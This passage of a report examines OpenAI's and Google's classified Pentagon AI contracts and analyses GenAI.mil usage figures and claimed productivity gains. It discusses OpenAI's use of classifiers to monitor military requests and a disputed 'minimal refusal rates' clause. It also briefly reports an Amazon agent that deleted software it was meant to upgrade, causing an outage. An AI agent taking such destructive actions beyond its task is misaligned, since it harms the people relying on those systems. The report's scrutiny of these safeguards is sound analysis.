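OpenAI also argues that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because it supplies them only through the cloud, while such a weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself or nearby, which engineers call edge deployment. Relying on the cloud is an obstacle for a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming. But a weapon with a working connection could receive instructions from a distant data center, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026) noted that cloud networks can potentially run automated decision-making systems. OpenAI's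 statement that it is "confident that this cannot happen" is therefore too strong.

### The surveillance clause and its March amendment

OpenAI's first surveillance clause had a similar weakness. It barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, and it tied that limit to a list of existing laws. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government can lawfully buy huge amounts of information from data brokers, and that using AI to analyze it could amount to mass surveillance. Amodei had raised the same concern.

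After widespread criticism, OpenAI and the Pentagon added two sentences to their agreement on March 2. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ...". The second extends this ban to deliberate tracking with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

This is the best example in the published terms of a limit that goes beyond existing law. If the Pentagon bought location records from a broker and asked ChatGPT to work out which Americans had attended a protest, the purchase might be legal, but the request would appear to break the contract. The amendment also drops the word "mass", so the limit would also cover deliberately tracking one person.

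The wording could still allow some surveillance of Americans. The first sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it prohibits only what those laws already prohibit. Because of the words "intentionally" and "deliberate", the prohibition might not cover information about Americans that turns up while an analyst is investigating a foreigner. Warren asked Hegseth whether the agreements allow such incidental surveillance.

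OpenAI also said the Pentagon had promised not to use its services in intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman said serving those agencies would require "a follow-on modification" to the contract. The two sentences OpenAI published do not contain this promise, so it may appear elsewhere in the contract or may be only an assurance. The May announcement covered Level 7 networks, and Warren asked whether OpenAI's terms had changed by then. The full terms remained unpublished in September.

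The March amendment makes the Pentagon's position on Anthropic harder to understand. The department had rejected Anthropic's surveillance limit because it wanted to allow all lawful uses, then accepted a clause from OpenAI that appears to rule out some of them. A person familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had offered Anthropic some of its own language in February, but that Anthropic thought the department could set those limits aside when it chose. Warren asked whether any of the eight companies got terms that the Pentagon had not offered Anthropic.

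### Who could enforce the limits?

Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that restating a legal requirement in a contract can change the remedies available when the government violates that requirement. OpenAI generally could not sue the Pentagon for violating someone else's Fourth Amendment rights, but it could claim that the Pentagon had broken its contract. OpenAI says it could then end the agreement.

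To do that, OpenAI would first have to find out about a violation. OpenAI says it can run and update classifiers, programs that sort requests into categories such as ordinary research and prohibited surveillance, and use them to verify that the military respects its red lines. Tillipman (2026), a paper from George Washington University's law school, argues that OpenAI's control of the cloud and the safety software may restrict the Pentagon more in practice than the written limits Anthropic wanted. The comparison with Claude Gov supports this argument, because Anthropic could not see or block the Pentagon's prompts.

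How well this works depends on details that remain secret. A classifier may catch a request to follow a named American, but a list of phone numbers doesn't show who owns them or why the analyst wants them. The contract could also cause a dispute if OpenAI's filters block something Pentagon lawyers consider lawful, because the Pentagon may use the models for all lawful purposes and OpenAI has discretion over the filters. The published excerpts do not settle which term would prevail.

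OpenAI describes its cleared employees as another safeguard. The February 27 contract, however, assigns the company's engineers to help government staff install and use the system, and allows the military to send them to "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. An engineer at a command headquarters might notice misuse, but their job would be to make the product useful to the same people who might be misusing it.

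Tillipman concludes that people arguing publicly over company red lines have missed a larger problem, which is that the government does not secure enough transparency, audit rights and safeguards when it buys AI through commercial routes.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's records also include a clause that seems to contradict OpenAI's promise to keep its guardrails. The copy of amendment P00003 that the government released provides for "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates".

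OpenAI says the copy was an early draft, that it rejected the language, and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. The government's account changed. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, told The Intercept hours later to disregard this, and said days afterward that it was not final. A Pentagon spokesperson then said that the phrase appears in no active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. (The site is suing OpenAI in a separate copyright case.)

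The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon wanted, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI agreed to it. The signed February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining "Mission Models", but the government redacted the text beneath it, so readers can't check what replaced the disputed phrase.

Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute scientist who criticized the 2025 awards, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably meant "little or no safeguards". The phrase could also have a narrower meaning. The public version of ChatGPT refuses to help prioritize drone strikes, and a military customer would reasonably want a model that can discuss strikes. A model could do that more often and still refuse to help track Americans. The Pentagon did not specify in the released text which refusals it wanted to reduce.

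### Objections from Google's staff

On the day Google signed, more than 600 of its employees urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military AI work. They worked at Google DeepMind, Google Cloud and other divisions, and more than 20 were directors, senior directors or vice presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). In their letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026), they wrote, "As people working on AI, we know that these systems can centralize power," and added that the systems also make mistakes.

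The employees wanted Google to reject classified work entirely, not negotiate better contract terms. They argued that this was the only way to be sure of avoiding "inhumane or extremely harmful" uses. Their demand would also have ruled out harmless jobs such as translating diplomatic documents. But it is easier to understand given the terms Google reportedly accepted, because a company with no veto and no known oversight role has little way to tell harmless jobs from harmful ones.

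Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company, answered in a memo the next day. According to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*, he wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days and still thought it important to support national security responsibly. The company told reporters that its government work included logistics, cybersecurity, fleet maintenance and defending critical infrastructure. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer in Britain, said management had encouraged staff to trust the leadership, "but it's all left very broad", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*.

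A similar protest had succeeded in 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used Google's AI to analyze drone footage. Several resigned, and Google let the contract lapse. This time Google kept the deal. Staff concerns may still influence the company in narrower cases. Tom's Hardware reports that Google withdrew in February from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. OpenAI stayed in the contest as part of another company's team, providing models to translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and said this complied with its usage policies.

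### Money and access

The Pentagon has not announced a price for any of the classified deals. Breaking Defense noted that the May 1 announcements did not specify how much the companies would receive, "if anything". The only relevant figure is from HigherGov, which still showed $1,999,999 for OpenAI's whole agreement a month after the classified amendment. The Pentagon may be paying through later orders, a cloud supplier or a classified budget, or OpenAI may have paid for the first months of service itself.

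Users do not reach these models through GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. Vincent reported in September 2026 that suppliers and methods differ between that website and the classified systems. Analysts on classified systems can use ChatGPT and Grok inside Palantir's Maven, which passes their questions to a model much as it did with Claude. Google's API access would allow a similar arrangement, though none of the reports identifies a classified system that uses Gemini.

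Which contract governs a model inside Maven is not publicly known. If ChatGPT runs there under Palantir's contract, as Claude did, the limits OpenAI negotiated with the Pentagon to protect Americans would cover that use only if Palantir's contract repeats them or the Pentagon applies them to every use of the model.

Much of the classified work may be ordinary paperwork. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon adviser now at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told DefenseScoop that the new models could help with read-aheads, rigid forms and talking points. Kahn called the move "long overdue", but said users would need training against automation bias, the tendency to leave too much to a machine. Kahn thought having several models could help, because people who see two systems give different answers learn that either can be wrong.

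## How much GenAI.mil is used, and for what

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary in Emil Michael's office, told a conference on September 22, 2026 that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil. He said about half a million of them were "power users" who seemed to use generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). Out of three million Pentagon personnel, that means more than half had tried the site and about one in six were power users. Michael counts the workforce as 3.5 million, which would put the share who have tried the site just under half.

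Officials have released a new user figure almost every month since the launch. Most of these figures include everyone who has ever logged in, but a few cover only people who used the site in one week or on a typical day, and news reports have often confused these measures.

### Total, weekly and daily users

Much of the confusion dates from June 12, when Michael told an audience at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, that 1.5 million people were "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says*, 2026). *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) accordingly reported 1.5 million daily users. But eleven days later CDAO (2026) put the number of people who "have used" the site at over 1.6 million, so Michael's figure was almost certainly a running total too. If 1.5 million people had used the site every day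 in June, two-thirds of them would have had to stop by September to leave Mazol's half a million.

*Defense leaders scale agents for mission advantage*, an undated promotional page from Google Public Sector, also claims that Gemini on GenAI.mil has 1.7 million daily users, more than three times Mazol's number.

GenAI.mil started with no users on December 9, 2025. Karen Dahut of Google told Nextgov that it had 500,000 users within a week and 1 million within a month. The usual starting figure, 80,000 users in December 2025, is misleading. Michael gave it as the number of AI users that month, and Constantin treated it as GenAI.mil's number at launch. Mazol used the same figure for people across the department who had used generative AI by the time the second Trump administration began, on "homebrew, bespoke models" from places such as the Air Force's research laboratory.

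Growth was much slower after that, and the site took about five more months to add the next half million users. The often repeated March figures of 1.2 million users and 40 million prompts come from a March 10 report by Bloomberg Government, which had interviewed Michael about Google's agents. On April 23 two officials gave different totals. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary, spoke of 1.2 million "discrete users", according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents* (2026), while Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that more than 1.3 million people were actively using the site. A month later CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) repeated the 1.3 million figure from a LinkedIn post by Michael's office.

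The latest figure, from the Pentagon's top AI officer, conflicts with Mazol's. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported it a day or two after Mazol gave a lower number for everyone who had ever used the site. A weekly count can't exceed the all-time total, so at least one of the two figures is out of date or counts something else. Mazol may have repeated an old total, since *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) had reported nearly the same number on July 2. The weekly figure could also count someone twice if they used both Gemini and ChatGPT.

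| Date | Count | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before launch | About 80,000 | People using generative AI of any kind at the Pentagon | Harper |
| Mid-December 2025 | 500,000 | Users in the first week, according to Google | Nextgov |
| Early January 2026 | 1 million | Users in the first month, according to Google | Nextgov |
| February 9 | Over 1 million | "Unique users" since launch | Department of War |
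| March 10 | 1.2 million users, 40 million prompts | Totals since launch | Bloomberg Government |
| April 23 | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" | DefenseScoop |
| April 23 | Over 1.3 million | People "actively" using the site, with no period given | Nextgov |
| May 22 | 1.3 million users, 57 million prompts | Totals, probably several weeks old | CDO Magazine |
| June 12 | 1.5 million | Described as daily users, but probably a total since launch | DefenseScoop |
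| June 23 | Over 1.6 million | People who "have used" the site | CDAO |
| July 2 | Almost 1.7 million | Users, probably a total since launch | Kelley |
| September 22 | 1.7 million | People who have used the site | Harper |
| September 22 | About 500,000 | People who use it nearly every day | Harper |
| September 24 | Over 2 million | Users in one week | Graham |

The September counts appear to be the most recent as of early December 2026.

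Nearly all of these numbers, including every count through July, are in effect counts of Gemini users. Vincent reported that Gemini was the only commercial model on GenAI.mil until ChatGPT and Grok joined on August 31. Mazol spoke three weeks later, and Harper's account of the speech does not break down the users by model.

### Prompts, agents and training

The March figures work out to about 33 prompts per user over the site's first three months, or two to three a week. One prompt every working day would have been about 60, so the average user was well short of daily use.

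An average like this can result from a small group of heavy users and many light ones. If 200,000 people each sent ten prompts a week for those 13 weeks, they would account for 26 million of the 40 million prompts, and the other million users would have sent about one a week each. Mazol's split between half a million power users and everyone else suggests a similar pattern, though he was describing a later period.

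Use may have risen or fallen that spring, depending on how old the May figures are. CDO Magazine listed 870,000 agent sessions on May 22, but Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) reports an official's total of more than 1.1 million as of mid-April. A running total can't go down, so the May figures probably date from early April, unless the two offices counted sessions differently. If the total of 57 million prompts also dates from early April, people were sending more than 4 million a week by then, up from about 3 million before March 10. If that total was current in late May, the rate had fallen to about 1.6 million a week.

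By mid-April, about five weeks after Google's Agent Designer arrived, people had built over 103,000 agents and used them in 1.1 million sessions, or about 11 per agent. A session is one person using one agent once. Breaking Defense noted that a popular agent might have thousands of sessions a week, while someone might try a niche one once and never return. People were then running about 180,000 sessions a week, or roughly one for every seven people who had used GenAI.mil. That was somewhat below the average since the tool's release, as often happens once the novelty wears off.

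By June 23, CDAO was citing "hundreds of thousands" of agents. Building one takes only a few sentences of instructions, so that count shows that people experimented. The weekly sessions are a better guide to how many agents still save work.

Training has lagged far behind use. In March about 26,000 people had completed training, roughly one for every 46 of the platform's 1.2 million users. In June Michael said that 50,000 people had signed up for training and that there was a waiting list. Even if all 50,000 had finished, that would be one for every 30 of the 1.5 million users he announced the same day. These figures may leave out people who only used the free online material. The waiting list suggests that many employees wanted more instruction than they had received.

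Heavy use also requires money and computing power. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the September conference that "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me, mainly because of capacity." He wanted the department to match the size of the model to the job. A small, cheap model can probably reformat a memo as well as a large one. The choice of model matters far more for the half a million daily users than for the million or so others who have logged in, particularly if the Pentagon begins paying by use.

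### Why people logged in

The launch-day pop-up carried a link and the words "I want YOU to use AI", and some employees took it for a cybersecurity test. Quiroz-Gutierrez recounts that a senior Army official and the people in that official's office wondered whether someone was hacking their computers. Their suspicion was sensible, since many real attacks begin with an unexpected message urging people to click a link.

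Users had mixed reactions over the following week, and some told DefenseScoop they were concerned about accuracy, privacy and the lack of training. By February, the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force and Space Force had still all made GenAI.mil their preferred AI platform for general work. The Navy went furthest, and a spokesperson called it "the mandated platform" for all Department of the Navy users. The Coast Guard, which is normally part of the Department of Homeland Security, kept developing its own tool, Ask Hamilton, though its staff could reportedly use GenAI.mil too.

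Kliger told Nextgov that the growth had been "organic" because the Pentagon offers the tools without prescribing how people use them. That is hard to reconcile with Hegseth's instruction that every member of the department log in, or with the Navy's mandate. Glassman said that staff were "pressurized to use it" and that leaders were "cattle-driving" everything into GenAI.mil.

The total of 1.7 million users includes people who logged in once in December because a supervisor asked, so it reflects compliance with instructions as well as usefulness. The half million near-daily users are better evidence that the site helps people. Hegseth had also told staff to use AI every day, but so many people would be unlikely to keep using a tool for nine months if it slowed them down.

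Low use in some offices isn't necessarily a failure. Glassman told DefenseScoop that he doubted everyone would ever use the site, because the Pentagon employs "a lot of mechanics" and others who don't spend the day at a keyboard.

### What people use it for

Most of the uses officials describe are paperwork. Michael's simplest example was writing a job description. According to Breaking Defense, some of the most popular agents draft after-action reports and staff estimates, which set out what a unit would need to carry out an operation. Others describe images or analyze financial data and strategy documents. The Department of War also suggested that comptrollers, who manage budgets, could build their own apps for financial data.

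On June 26, the CDAO moved the search function of GAMECHANGER, an older tool that holds more than 50,000 defense policy documents, into GenAI.mil. The technology suits policy research because an officer who wants to know who may approve a foreign visitor can ask in plain language and then check the rule in the document itself.

Personnel paperwork is a more sensitive use. *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026), an unsigned repost of a news story, cites a Small Wars Journal article on service members who use generative AI for performance evaluations, medal citations and counseling statements. The repost does not establish that they all used GenAI.mil. Evaluations affect promotions, and a supervisor who gives a model two lines of notes may get back a fluent paragraph containing achievements that nobody can verify. The model could also make mediocre and excellent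 sergeants sound much the same.

Michael told his June audience that GenAI.mil's users were "the average employee" and not "the warfighters in Central Command", which was running the war against Iran. He also discussed using AI to time air strikes, which involves other systems.

### Reports to Congress

Officials praise GenAI.mil most for drafting the reports that Congress requires from the Pentagon. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites figures from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, showing that the number of these reports rose from about 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. Michael said a user could load the relevant papers and have the model write a draft in five hours instead of 200.

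Glassman gave the example of a team that had lost staff and owed Congress a report. He told them to use GenAI.mil and "do the best you can", a line that Hale put in the headline of *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (2026). About a week later, the team told him it was the best report they had written in five years. Glassman did not identify the report, so outsiders cannot compare it with earlier ones, and the assessment came from the team that wrote it.

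Many of these reports probably deserve little more effort than this. Congress often keeps requiring a report long after the reason for it has faded, and a model is well suited to updating last year's text with this year's numbers. But lawmakers use other reports to decide whether to continue a program. If a model copies an old delivery date into a report on a delayed aircraft, Congress may approve money based on an outdated schedule.

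Breaking Defense reports that a person is supposed to review an agent's draft before submitting it, but it is unclear how the Pentagon checks these drafts. The short-staffed teams with the most reason to use the tool also have the least time for that review.

### The claim of "months to days"

In June CDAO announced that GenAI.mil's users were "cutting many tasks from months to days". It did not list the tasks, say who had timed them, or give an earlier measurement for comparison, so readers can't check the claim from the announcement.

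The Pentagon has given a few examples elsewhere:

| Task | Before | With AI | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A report to Congress | 200 hours of staff time | 5 hours | Michael, as a general illustration |
| A database for managing personnel and accounts at Navy Recruiting Command | Several years | Three months | A user, through Kliger's team |
| Statements of work at a Defense Logistics Agency laboratory | Weeks | Hours | The laboratory's director, through Kliger's team |

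The last two examples came from people who had done the work, and they are specific enough to be believable. The laboratory director said the faster drafting had helped win $1 million in last-minute funding, and the Navy user expected the database to save ten weeks of labor a year. But officials chose these examples from more than a million users and had reason to choose the best. The "several years" for the database must be an estimate, since nobody built it without AI for comparison.

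Michael's 200 hours are harder to interpret because "staffing" a document at the Pentagon usually means both writing it and sending it to other offices for comments and approval. A model can shorten the writing, but reviewers in other offices can still take days to reply. It is also unclear whether his five hours include checking the draft against its sources.

If he is right and each of about 1,400 reports a year takes 195 fewer hours, the Pentagon would save 273,000 hours, equal to the work of about 140 full-time employees. That is tiny compared with its workforce of three million. Large savings would have to come from small improvements to very common tasks, such as emails, summaries and forms, and officials have published no estimate for those.

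Glassman told DefenseScoop that there won't necessarily be "cold, hard metrics" for the gains, and compared the problem to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with computers. He has a point about the department as a whole, where benefits would be spread thinly and hard to separate from the effects of budget cuts and a war, but this is a weaker excuse for not measuring single tasks. The Pentagon could give the same set of statements of work to two groups of contracting staff, let only one group use GenAI.mil, and record the hours each group spent, including corrections. Reviewers who did not know which group wrote each statement could then judge the quality.

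Evidence from the wider economy is mixed. Rogelberg cites analysts who found that AI was saving workers up to an hour a day but that overall productivity had risen little, if at all, because too few people used it. She also cites a survey in which only 9% of workers said they trusted AI for complex tasks. The Pentagon might do better because its rate of use is higher than most companies', but saving an hour helps only if people spend it on other useful work. Some of the hours saved at the Pentagon probably just make up for employees who left through the administration's resignation program. Glassman said that the department had lost "some really, really good people".

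### The GenAI.mil Task Force

The CDAO has set up a team to help units that don't know where to begin with AI. Collins (2026) reports in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that Army Captain Ryan Hetrick and Air Force Captain Anthony McHugh lead it. The team places technical experts inside operational units to build AI into their routines. It has worked with the XVIII Airborne Corps and one of the corps' divisions, the 82nd Airborne.

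This approach makes up for some of the missing training. A general course can explain what a prompt is, but an expert who sits with a supply section might notice, for example, that its staff retype the same equipment list into three reports each morning, and build an agent to do it for them. The approach is slow because one expert can help only a few offices at a time. During its visits, the team could also time tasks before and after a unit adopts the tool, which would give the CDAO better evidence than the anecdotes it has relied on so far.

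### Errors and oversight

Asked about mistakes, Michael said there is "risk in everything" and compared GenAI.mil to a web browser, which employees can also misuse and which Pentagon policies already cover. The comparison fits deliberate misuse, such as looking up forbidden material, better than it fits errors. A browser shows a page that someone else wrote, but a model writes new text that an employee may send out under their own name. The employee can then pass on a false figure without breaking any rule.

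Breaking Defense reported that Pentagon officials say they have plenty of safeguards for agents. One official pointed to Level 5 authorization, which does not cover the accuracy of answers. Robert Malpass, a deputy chief in the CDAO, said he was "on team 'Go Fast'" and praised a team that was working on how to evaluate the reliability of AI workflows.

Skeptics cited agents that had done damage elsewhere, including one at Amazon that reportedly deleted software it was supposed to upgrade and caused a 13-hour outage. GenAI.mil's agents could do little damage of that kind in the spring of 2026, when they could not send email. For now, the more likely harm is a wrong statement in a document that nobody checks, which would be much harder to notice than an outage. The CDAO's announcements of user totals have not included counts of errors or accidental disclosures of data.

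Government auditors have so far examined subjects related to GenAI.mil's use. In a March 2026 report covering the whole government, GAO warned that agencies could expose sensitive information as they adopt AI and asked the White House budget office for more privacy guidance, according to Rogelberg.

A year before GenAI.mil opened, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's* (2024) work on AI services and governance found that the CDAO was overdue on some of its duties. On June 29, 2026, the inspector general began checking which recommendations from that evaluation and four others remained open, according to the DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). The announcement does not mention GenAI.mil, but the investigators will visit the under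 secretary's office that runs it and may revise the evaluation's objective.
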